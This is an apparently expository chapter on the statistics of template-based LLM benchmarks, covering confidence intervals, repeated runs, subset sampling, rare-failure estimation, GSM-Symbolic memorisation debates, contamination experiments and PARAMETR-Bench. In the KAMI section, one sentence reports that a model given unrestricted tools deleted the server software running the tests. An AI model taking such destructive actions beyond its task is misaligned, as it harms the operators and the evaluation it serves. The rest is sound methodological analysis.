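Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs help on ordinary programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs each. For a typical model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%, and the largest reduction for any model was 23%. The reductions were small because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so luck affected only the remaining fifth.

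Repeats help more when many questions are of medium difficulty for the model. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, repeats can remove up to two thirds of the variance, which would narrow the interval by about 42%. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and expect repeats to matter more at higher temperatures.

They calculate that if a new problem costs c to write and each answer costs g, the best number of repeats is √(E/V × c/g), where V is the variance between problems. In their data, five repeats would be best if writing a problem cost as much as about 88 answers. With templates, another instance costs nothing to write, so c is zero and the best number is the minimum, one. Two or three runs are still worthwhile, because an author can't otherwise tell how much of the variation comes from luck.

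### Is the suite a sample or the whole job?

Whether the right standard error is 5.2 or 1.7 points depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If a reader wants to know how well a model does pharmacokinetics, the 25 templates are a sample of the many the author could have written, and the standard error is 5.2 points. If a hospital's software asks the model for exactly these 25 calculations, the templates cover everything the model will be asked, and the standard error is 1.7 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. A learner has to know those questions, so it doesn't matter how they were chosen.

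Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs, which treats the questions as independent, gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves.

Even the larger figure can be too small, because the formula assumes that the author drew the templates at random from the whole field. In practice, authors choose topics they know and questions whose answers a program can check, and no standard error accounts for the topics they left out.

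Templates are less cost-effective than they look if the score is meant to describe a whole field. In the example, a template with 20 instances contributes a variance of 0.06 + 0.15/20 = 0.0675, while a single question on an independently chosen topic contributes 0.21. The template therefore reduces the error only as much as about three separate questions (0.21/0.0675 ≈ 3.1). If an expert needs 12 hours to write a template and one hour to write an ordinary question, the $30,000 would buy 300 ordinary questions, with a standard error of 2.6 points, half that of the templates. Templates are better value when people need fresh versions of the questions or when only these particular tasks matter.

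### Comparing two models

Two models usually do worse on the same templates, so comparing their scores on the same test cancels much of the template error. The variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

If the two models in the example took different sets of 25 templates, the standard error of the difference would be 7.3 points (5.2 × √2). If they took the same templates, and template difficulty had a correlation of 0.8 between the two models, the template part of the variance would fall to 2 × 0.06 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.024, and the standard error to √(0.024/25 + 0.30/500), or 3.9 points. Using the same instances as well would usually reduce it further.

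HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Wang shows that when a typical pair of models each score about 50% on it, a difference has to be at least 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeats help much more here than Zhou and colleagues found, but they were estimating one model's score, where most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. When two similar models answer the same problems, that uncertainty largely cancels. What remains is mostly random variation in their answers, which repeats reduce.

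Even with paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking at the 95% level.

### What eight runs of KAMI showed

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested 35 model configurations on a suite of this kind, the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI) v0.1. The suite gives models tools and asks them to do office tasks, such as searching text, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. It has 19 templates with 30 instances each. A program randomises the questions and, where the task needs them, the files. Most configurations went through the suite eight times, answering 4,560 questions each.

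The total scores were stable, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.66 to 2.13 points. Scores on individual templates were less stable. Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 74.6% overall, passed between 10 and 20 of the 30 instances of one database template, depending on the run.

Roig also ran four of the models on both AMD and Intel hardware. For three models, the two scores were within 0.3 points of each other, and for the fourth they differed by 1.9. The software versions were not always the same, so even the 1.9-point gap may not be due to the hardware.

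The published 95% interval for Llama 4 Maverick, 73.8–75.3%, reflects only the variation between runs. If the 19 templates are treated as a sample of office work, the published counts for each template give a standard error of about 7 points for Maverick and about 11 for Qwen3-14B, which scored 58.7%. Qwen3-14B passed eleven templates at least 94% of the time and seven at most 6% of the time, so its total depends heavily on how many of each kind the suite contains.

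Llama 4 Maverick's lead of 15.9 points is clear on these 19 templates but less certain for office tasks in general. Comparing the two models template by template gives a standard error of 7.8 points and a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 32. The interval includes zero, so the lead is not quite statistically significant. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because some templates are variants of one another. Three of them use the same database task with different answer formats.

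A template author's choices can change scores substantially, as one pair of templates shows. Both ask for the number of orders above a certain value in a certain region. After seeing how two models failed on the first, Roig gave a database column a clearer name in the second and added advice to start by looking up the database's structure. The average score across all models rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30.

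Roig concluded that eight runs took too much time and money. The project used more than 3,500 hours of computing, some of it on repeats after failures. In one case, a model with unrestricted tools deleted the server software that ran the tests. Each question averaged about 30,400 input tokens and 1,970 output tokens. The input count is much higher because the model rereads the conversation at every step. At that rate, 4,560 questions would cost about $1,470 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Roig suggests three runs with 20 instances per template to eliminate weak models, and nine more runs for the best two or three. This would save money, but it would not reduce the error from having only 19 templates.

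### Running fewer questions

Running only part of a benchmark also saves money. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that a random subset usually reproduces the full score closely, but is occasionally much too easy or too hard. Models tend to fail the same questions, so such a subset moves all their scores in the same direction, and testing more models does not average out the error.

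Their method, BestRand, tries to avoid the unlucky draws:

1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the subset needed, and run five "probe" models on it.
2. Calculate each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool and calculate the probe models' averages on each, using the answers already collected.
4. Keep the subset whose averages are closest to those of the pool, and run all other models on that subset alone.

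They tested it on 70 benchmarks. The table shows the average distance from the full score, in points.

| Questions kept | Text benchmarks: random | BestRand | Agent benchmarks: random | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 6.27 | 13.32 | 11.94 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.73 | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 1.56 |

BestRand's average improvement is modest. Its main benefit is that it picks bad subsets less often, roughly halving the risk of a large error compared with random sampling and two other competitive methods. It also worked when the probe models were older than the models tested, while methods that learn from past results did worse than random sampling in that case.

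A suite built from templates can get a similar benefit without probe models, because its author already knows which questions belong together. Suppose the 500-question suite, which has 20 instances of each of 25 templates, has to shrink to 100 questions. The score on 100 randomly chosen questions would typically differ from the full score by about 4.1 points. Keeping four instances of every template would reduce that difference to about 3.5 points, while keeping all 20 instances of only five templates would raise it to about 10.4. The suite with four instances per template costs a fifth as much to run, and its standard error as an estimate of ability in the whole field is 6.2 points instead of 5.2.

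### After the best models pass

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares that tests made of text-only questions that are easy to grade and take experts a few hours are obsolete. The best models have saturated such tests, and most templates with automatic checkers produce questions of this kind. The article suggests dropping one of these features, for example by adding images, setting much longer tasks, or asking for things that no human can do but a program can check. It says reasoning tests are still useful for finding out why models fail at larger tasks.

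A saturated suite is good at detecting regressions, the use Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind for unit tests. If a model normally fails 0.1% of instances, runs of 500 questions should average about one failure for every two runs. Five or more failures would occur by chance in only about one run in 6,000, so they almost certainly mean something has changed. In a suite where the model normally scores 70%, five extra failures would be within the normal variation between runs.

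A suite is an expensive way to detect that a model has changed, however. Chauvin and colleagues compared their one-letter test with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The algebra questions detected small changes to five open models almost as well, but asking them every hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for the one-letter test. It makes sense to run the cheap test often and, when it detects a change, run the full suite to see which skills are worse.

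Saturated templates can also measure rare failures, but this takes many questions. A model that passes 500 out of 500 could still fail up to 0.6% of the time. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take ten million random instances.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reduces this number by using the way failures cluster on a few slot values. In a question about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another question, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when a recipe ratio contained one cup of water. The model converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, although the question only needed the ratio.

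The method begins by drawing all slot values with equal probability and noting which instances fail. Over ten rounds, it gradually makes the values that appear in failures more likely. It always mixes in some ordinary draws, so that it doesn't miss other kinds of failure. The final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling:

failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(z) × P(z)/Q(z).

Here N is the number of instances, f(z) is 1 if instance z fails and 0 if it passes, P(z) is its probability under equal sampling, and Q(z) is its probability under the new sampling. If an instance is five times as likely to appear as before, its failure counts one fifth as much.

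Tests of this method covered nine templates and three small models. An instance counted as failed only if the majority vote of several answers was wrong or tied, a rule meant to filter out random slips. For the same precision, equal sampling usually needed 1 to 17 times as many instances as this method. The highest ratio, 156, came from a single combination of model and template. Savings were small where failures were common or scattered, and each instance still needed up to 24 answers for the vote.

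On the question about remoras, with 16 answers per vote, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An ordinary test would have given all three models 100%. These rates depend on the values the template allows, which here include the three-mile dolphin. Removing 2/7 from the list of fractions in the juggling question would eliminate most of gpt-oss-20b's failures there without improving the model. A hospital that wanted a failure rate for the infusion template would therefore have to sample volumes and clearances at the frequencies found in its own patients.

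## Experiments with fresh versions of the same question

How often a model fails on a template depends on the values in the slots. The values in a published question may be unusually easy for a model, because its training data may have included that question and its answer. To test this, researchers change the names and numbers, keep the required reasoning the same, and compare the scores.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the GSM8K school problems into templates that generate new versions of each question. In one template, a cook peels shrimps and then sautés them in batches. If she peels 6 a minute, sautés 30 in 10 minutes and has 90 to prepare, she needs 15 minutes for peeling and three batches of 10 minutes, or 45 minutes in total. In another instance, which takes the same steps to solve, she has 180 clams, peels 12 a minute and sautés 45 in 17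 minutes, so the answer is 15 + 4 × 17 = 83 minutes.

### What a lower score can mean

A model that correctly answers 45 to the original question but fails to get 83 on the new version may have memorised the 45. It may instead have slipped on the arithmetic, since 4 × 17 is harder than 3 × 10, or the difference may be chance. A model that has memorised nothing and solves every question 80% of the time will get the original right and the new version wrong in 16% of pairs, and do the opposite in another 16%.

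The template can also be at fault. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) includes a GSM-Symbolic question about a man who hires a car from 3 PM to 9 PM and gets one hour free. The first paid hour costs $13 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". He owes $117 for the five paid hours if every later hour costs $26, but $403 if the price doubles each hour. Both readings give $39 for two paid hours, so the wording is ambiguous only for some values. The paper presents the question as an example of a model failing, because a small model, phi-2, kept doubling the price past the fortieth hour.

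Researchers can partly tell these explanations apart. If a model has memorised the originals, its score drops when the values change, but one set of new versions should be no harder for it than another. Arithmetic errors become more common as the numbers grow, and mostly disappear when the model can run code. Chance differences can raise or lower scores, and shrink as the number of questions grows. Every model tends to fail a faulty instance, so Mirzadeh and colleagues reread any question that fewer than two of their models had solved. They also read ten instances of each template before testing.

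### Early tests with code and competition problems

*Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) contains 60 templates for programming questions, each with 100 instances. In one, the model must write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from position p₁ to position p₂, "both inclusive". Without those two words, a program that stopped just before p₂ would be equally reasonable.

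The same two numbers fill the blanks in the checker's unit tests and reference solution. A model's program has to pass the unit tests and give the same output as the reference solution on randomly generated lists. The unit tests cover edge cases, such as a list with no even numbers, and the random lists cover ordinary ones.

Honarvar and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, at two temperature settings, and asked each question five times. A template's score is the share of its 500 programs that pass. GPT-4 did best, but every model solved many templates only partly. At temperature zero, the models more often solved a template completely or failed it completely. When a model solves a template only partly, a breakdown by instance shows whether particular values cause the failures.

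Turbulence uses only questions written from scratch, so that the models could not have seen them. Because there are no published originals to compare with, it measures how consistent a model is when the values in a question template change, rather than how much the model has memorised.

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, as programs that generate new versions. They called the result MATH(). The 2,060 include every problem that any of their 13 models had solved in its original form. They then generated three sets of new versions.

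Their measure, the reasoning gap, compares two accuracies. S is the share of original problems a model solves. F is the share it solves in the original form and in all three new versions. The gap is

(S − F)/S.

A model that solves 50% of the original problems but only 15% in all four forms has a gap of 70%. The models' gaps ranged from 58.35% to 80.31%.

A model with no memorised answers could also produce these figures. Suppose a model solves each version of a problem with probability q, independently of the others. If it solves the original, the probability that it also solves all three new versions is q³, so its gap is 1 − q³. With q = 75% the gap is 58%, and with q = 58% it is 80%. The measure therefore mixes memorisation with ordinary unreliability. Srivastava and colleagues also used simple prompts, and expected better ones to narrow the gaps.

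Errors in the answer key provide more specific evidence of memorisation. One MATH problem asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2. The solutions are −2 and 1, but the key lists only 1. Srivastava and colleagues found models whose answers matched similar faulty keys. When the team corrected the problems and changed the values, the matches disappeared. A model that leaves out −2 is at least as likely to have memorised the key as to have made a mistake.

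### Fifty versions of a school test

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 instances of each of their 100 templates. This gave them 50 tests, each with one version of each of the 100 original questions, which they ran on 25 models. They report that for 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the 50 new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

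Another set of questions included a detail that should not affect the answer. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, and five of the last batch are a bit small. The question asks how many kiwis he has. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Original questions | New versions, average | New versions with an irrelevant detail |
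|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Adding irrelevant details lowered scores far more than changing the values did. But the added details test whether a distraction can mislead a model, which has little to do with whether it memorised the original question. On new versions without these details, GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's rose slightly.

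Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the steps in their training data. They based this partly on how much the 50 scores varied. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, but chance alone would produce a spread of this size. A model with a 79% chance of answering each question correctly would have scores with a standard deviation of 4.1 points on tests of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of only 3.0 points.

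Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 that several of the paper's results were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score. They treated the original score as exact, even though a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points.

In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner would solve either every version of a question or none, so any variation counts against the model. They accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Their standard for reasoning is reasonable, but it does not show whether the models did better on the original questions because those questions were in their training data.

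### The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic

Długosz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models, all openly available and with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each one, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a type of regression for data that come in groups:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + u.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term u represents how easy each template is for the model. It is called a random effect because the regression treats the 100 values of u as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. Without u, the regression would treat the 51 versions of one question as 51 independent pieces of evidence.

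The odds ratio, e^β₁, is 1 if new values make no difference. For phi-2 it was 0.23, so if the model had an 80% chance of solving a question in its original form (odds of 4 to 1), it would have a 48% chance with new values (odds of 0.92 to 1). To measure the uncertainty, the team refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed.

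Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions, and scores fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. When Długosz and colleagues tested each model separately, the drop was statistically significant for eight. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one should be significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, only phi-2's drop was still significant.

The other drops may still be real. The experiment has only one original version of each question, so it can't detect small effects, and no drop of less than 6.9 points was significant. Scores fell for 19 models, but this is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have easier numbers than their templates usually produce, every model will do worse on the new versions.

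#### Separating large numbers from failed reasoning

The originals do have smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To allow for this, they gave each question a score,

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

where the sum covers every whole number n written in digits. A question about 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total has γ = 7.4. Making one of the numbers ten times as large adds 1. They then put γ into the regression alongside V, so that β₁ measured the effect of a new version with numbers of the same size.

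The table shows the eight models with significant drops. The first two columns of figures are percentages.

| Model | Original questions | New versions | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
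| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |

After the correction, half of the drops were no longer significant, and Długosz and colleagues attribute these drops to the larger numbers. The odds ratios support this well for Phi-3.5-mini and partly for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but gemma-2b's barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.49. Its drop had been close to the significance threshold, so a small change was enough to make it non-significant.

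The measure γ is also crude. It ignores fractions, decimals and the type of calculation, so it may miss some of the extra arithmetic.

#### Changing the form of the answer

The team then changed the eight worked examples in the prompt. Two new prompts used ordinary language. One changed the wording, and the other also listed the given quantities before the solution. Two others had the model write a short Python program, which the computer ran, so the model no longer had to do the arithmetic.

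Phi-2 gave the clearest result, scoring 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the new versions when it wrote a simple program. Długosz and colleagues conclude that its reasoning was largely intact and its arithmetic was weak. Phi-2 may also have memorized many of the original results, which would explain why writing code raised its score by 27 points on the new versions but only 3 on the originals.

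For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the new prompts. The gap can close because a model does better on the new versions or because it does worse on the originals. Llama-3-8B's score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16% with the two ordinary-language prompts, often because it returned nothing. With gemma-2b, listing the quantities first closed the gap, and the team takes this as a sign that the model had trouble tracking which number belonged to which object. But its score on the originals was 21% with the plainer wording and 12% with the list, and this difference accounts for most of the narrowing.

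Długosz and colleagues identify only two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, whose drops they attribute purely to patterns learned in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues' finding that scores tend to be lower on new versions of a question holds for small models from 2023 and 2024. It does not justify their conclusion that language models in general do not reason, because arithmetic, prompt format and chance can each explain much of the drop.

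#### An apparent copying error

The two studies disagree widely about some models. Model updates since the first study could account for part of this, but a simpler explanation is probably the repeated figures in Mirzadeh and colleagues' printed results. Five models there have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as a sister model with extra training in following instructions. One of these results is the largest drop in their paper, 24.4 points for Gemma-7b, which fell by 0.3 points in the re-evaluation. Długosz and colleagues report the largest disagreements for the originals, the new versions and the size of the drop, and all three involve one of these pairs.

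### Searching for the hard versions

Random instances can miss the ones that are difficult for a model. In *LPDS* ("logic-preserving difficulty scaling"), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for these difficult instances, using only values that the template allows. They applied the search to 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic, EngTrace and FinChain (a set of finance problems).

Their measure of difficulty comes from inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Mondorf and colleagues average these vectors over a whole response to get a single vector H. They do the same for 200 correct responses to other instances of the template, and calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the correct responses vary. The difficulty of an instance is

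(H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ).

This measure is large when a response differs from the correct ones in ways that correct ones seldom differ from each other. For Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong response scored higher than a right one 74 to 80% of the time, depending on the set of templates. The model's uncertainty about its own words was little better than chance at distinguishing wrong responses from right ones.

The search starts from one instance and changes one slot at a time. It uses a quick calculation on the text of each new question to select promising candidates, and adds some others at random. The model answers these, and the search keeps the 16 most difficult and repeats the process 15 times. It can try up to 3,840 instances per template. After six rounds on GSM-Symbolic, Llama-3.1-8B typically failed every instance the search had kept.

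Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower across all the instances the search tried than on the original questions, and 9.7% lower on the same number of random instances. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, with a drop of only 2.3% under the search, but its accuracy on the hardest 5% of the instances was only 42%.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that random sampling overstates robustness. Random sampling misses rare failures, but unlike the search, it gives an unbiased estimate of how often a model fails on the values the template allows. The search targets responses that resemble failures, so it should produce a high failure rate. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also concentrates on failures, but it corrects for this when estimating the rate.

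Versions of a question with the same logic can also differ in how hard their arithmetic is. Mondorf and colleagues found that responses to questions of medium difficulty usually contained small arithmetic errors, while responses to those of high difficulty often went badly wrong. A search for failures also tends to find defects in the template, such as values that make the wording ambiguous, so an author can debug a template by reading its hardest instances before publishing it.

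All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on school problems, as gpt-oss-20b's tiny failure rate on the remora template suggests. In *BeyondBench*, which generates new reasoning problems for every test, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81% without tools, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's fell by 43.95%. Calculation therefore still matters for newer models when the problems are hard enough. However, these problems have no published originals, so the results do not measure memorisation.

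### Can a model learn the template?

Changing the values in a question stops a model from passing with a memorised answer, but not with a memorised procedure. A model trained on thousands of instances of the infusion template could learn to divide the volume by the clearance and multiply by 2.303, and it would pass part (d) with any seed. It might still fail if the question asked for the concentration after five hours, which is 4.6 mg/L with the first instance's values. That failure matters only if the score is meant to measure more than the template's four calculations.

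In two experiments, Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to GSM-Symbolic instances it had got wrong, then tested it on templates it had not trained on. Training on the easiest third of these instances raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 72.9%, while training on the hardest third raised it to 83.0%. The exact gains are uncertain because they set aside only 15% of the templates for testing.

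Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 instances of 50 templates that each had one extra condition. The model improved slightly on other templates of that kind but did worse on templates with two extra conditions.

Training on some templates can therefore improve a model's performance on new ones, at least when they are similar. Both teams kept their training and test templates separate, so neither measured the gain from training on the test templates themselves, which is probably larger.

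#### Planting test questions in the training data

Most studies of contamination look for signs of it in finished models, whose training data outsiders usually can't see. *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks* instead describes a controlled experiment in which the researchers trained language models from scratch and varied how many copies of a benchmark's test questions they put into the training data.

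*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) explains that earlier work had mostly used multiple-choice tests, while newer benchmarks require the model to write out an answer. Even a single copy of the test set in the training data reduced the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, below the minimum the researchers calculated for training on clean data. Further training on fresh data weakened this effect. Training afterwards on the benchmark's official practice questions raised the scores of models with little contamination but lowered the scores of heavily contaminated models.

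The study also found that long solutions are exponentially harder to memorise than short ones, and that a high sampling temperature weakens the effect of contamination. The finding about length matters for templates because their checkers usually test only a short final answer. A model that has memorised "18.4 hours" can pass part (d) without reproducing the derivation. Changing the values in the question removes this shortcut. However, the contamination in the experiment consisted of copies of fixed questions, so the results do not show how much a model would gain from seeing other instances of a template.

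#### Withholding instances or withholding templates

An evaluator can test whether a model has memorised published instances by comparing its scores on them with its scores on new instances of the same templates. If the model has learned the templates themselves, both scores will rise and the comparison won't reveal it. To detect that, the evaluator needs unpublished templates.

Withheld templates give a much less precise comparison than new instances of published templates, because some templates are harder than others. In the suite of 25 templates with 20 instances each, using the variances from the budget example, the standard error of the difference between published and new instances is 2.4 points, so an inflation of about 5 points would be detectable. With 25 published and 25 withheld templates, the standard error is 7.3 points, and the inflation would have to be about 14 points to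 be detectable. The evaluator can improve the comparison by giving both sets to an older model, trained before the publication date, and subtracting its score difference from that of the model being tested.

Srivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping their programs secret. They planned to release three new sets of questions every quarter, made from the same programs. Secrecy protects the programs for a time, although a model can still learn from the released questions. It also stops other researchers from generating their own questions or checking the reference solutions, which weakens the claim that such benchmarks are repeatable.

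### PARAMETR-Bench

*PARAMETR-Bench* publishes some of its questions on purpose, with their answers, to see whether later models will have learned them. A particle physicist built it as a personal project. It has four tasks in which an AI agent analyses scientific data:

- In the Hubble constant task, the agent measures how fast an invented universe is expanding, from the light of its galaxies and of variable stars called Cepheids.
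- The Cepheid task works in the other direction, using the galaxies to find how a star's brightness depends on how fast it pulsates.
- In the particle task, the agent reconstructs the tracks of electrons and positrons in a simplified detector and works out the mass of the unknown particle they came from.
- In the Lissajous task, it reads the frequency of a power supply from looping curves on a screen.

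A seed determines the data in each task, including the right answer. The particle's mass is different every time, and the Hubble constant is drawn from a distribution centred away from its real value, so an agent that gives the textbook value gets the answer wrong. The agent can run Python, open images and read files in an isolated environment without internet access. It has ten turns, since a trial with 15 turns did not improve the results.

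#### Rubrics from the same data

Grading a four-step analysis takes more than one number, so a rubric is used. The program that generates the data also fills in the rubric, so the two always agree. One rubric template tests whether the model found that galaxy {galaxy_ID} has redshift {z}, or a value within a given interval. Redshift is the stretching of light by the expansion of space. For one instance, the program fills in galaxy GID075008 and a redshift between 0.02928 and 0.03028. A model grader answers yes or no for each line, and a program adds up the weighted results.

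Rubric lines with exact values are harder to pass by chance than lines like "Did the model perform a linear regression?". Someone who reads the published code can't learn the values in advance, and a formula that is only partly right will fail on some seeds. But as with any template, a mistake in the generator makes the grading of every instance unreliable.

#### The first results

In May 2026, the physicist tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the hardest setting, with four seeds per task. Sonnet and Gemini did best, DeepSeek did worst, and all four were weakest at extracting data from images. In a smaller test with two seeds, Sonnet and Gemini had their lowest scores on the hard setting, as intended, but did better on the medium setting than on the easy one.

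Agents sometimes used different methods on nearly identical instances. On one seed of the Lissajous task, Sonnet opened images 48 times, far more than on two other seeds. On one seed of the particle task, Gemini never opened the image showing the detector's layout and worked out the layout from the data instead. This solution is valid because of the task's simplifications, though the task's author had not thought of it. It would have failed a rubric line that required the agent to read the image.

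Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the responses. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then graded them all again as a check on whether Haiku favoured Sonnet, a model from the same company. The scores changed by less than the margin of error and showed no sign of favouritism. This comparison would not detect a mistake that both graders make.

#### Waiting for a leak

The contamination experiment uses two sets of seeds. The public set is seeds 10 to 13, whose data, instructions and completed rubrics anyone can download. The private set comes from the same generator at the same difficulty, but the physicist has not released it. If a future model trains on the public files and memorises them, it should do better on the public seeds than on the private ones. The physicist tested the four models from May on both sets at the start, which provides a baseline. The plan is to check again after about a year, so a first result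 is likely around the middle of 2027.

The design is sound, but the experiment is small. Each run has about 1,900 rubric lines from only 16 instances, and lines within an instance tend to pass or fail together. If scores on different instances of a task have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two sets of 16 has a standard error of about 7 points. Memorisation would then have to raise the public score by about 14 points to be clearly visible. It would help to compare each new model with the baseline for the same seeds and to add more seeds before the next test.

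The physicist suggests that finding no difference would be evidence that the design resists contamination even after direct exposure. The same result could also mean that no developer included the files in the training data. The generator's code is public too, so a model could learn how to do the four analyses and improve equally on both sets of seeds. To detect that, the experiment would need a fifth task that nobody outside the project has seen.

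## Reports from expert fields

PARAMETR-Bench takes its correct answers from simulated data, ProtStructQA from predicted protein structures, and KAMI from generated office files. Benchmarks in other fields have taken theirs from economic theory, textbook equations, chemistry software, databases and the scoring rules doctors apply to patients. Most accounts of how well this worked come from the people who built the benchmark. The exception is medicine, where other researchers have audited the answer key.

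### Economics

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models make rational choices. Economists disagree about many real decisions, so the team wrote questions only where theory gives a definite answer. Where theory allows several answers, the question specifies which one to give, such as a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone). The team divided rational choice into 64 "elements of rationality", such as ignoring money already spent, and produced questions for 49 of them.

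A STEER template is looser than the infusion template. It consists of written instructions and one good example, which GPT-4 Turbo uses to write new questions in the same style. Each template has a subject, such as finance or medicine, and a difficulty grade from 1 to 13. This process produced 24,500 multiple-choice questions.

A program removed badly formatted questions, and two people checked 2,450 of the rest. They accepted 98.54%, so if the unchecked questions are equally good, the whole set contains about 360 flawed ones. Raman and colleagues also report checking 100 questions for every combination of element, subject and grade, which would be at least 4,900 questions, so it is unclear how they distributed the checks.

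The checkers judged whether a question had the intended style and difficulty and tested the right element. A separate check of the answer key would be useful at the higher grades. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the 14 models tested, but from grade 9 up it did no better than guessing on questions it had written. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat guessing at all.

STEER records which elements depend on which others, though it has no subcomponents. In game theory, for example, a player can simplify a game by repeatedly crossing out "dominated" strategies, those that are worse than another strategy whatever the opponent does. This requires reading a table of payoffs, comparing the payoffs, and reasoning about what the opponent believes. STEER tests these abilities in separate questions, so an evaluator can trace a failure to a simpler skill.

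#### Templates that a model rewrites

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) covers supply and demand in markets where no single buyer or seller can move the price. The team wrote the first templates by hand, with labelled slots such as {cost}.

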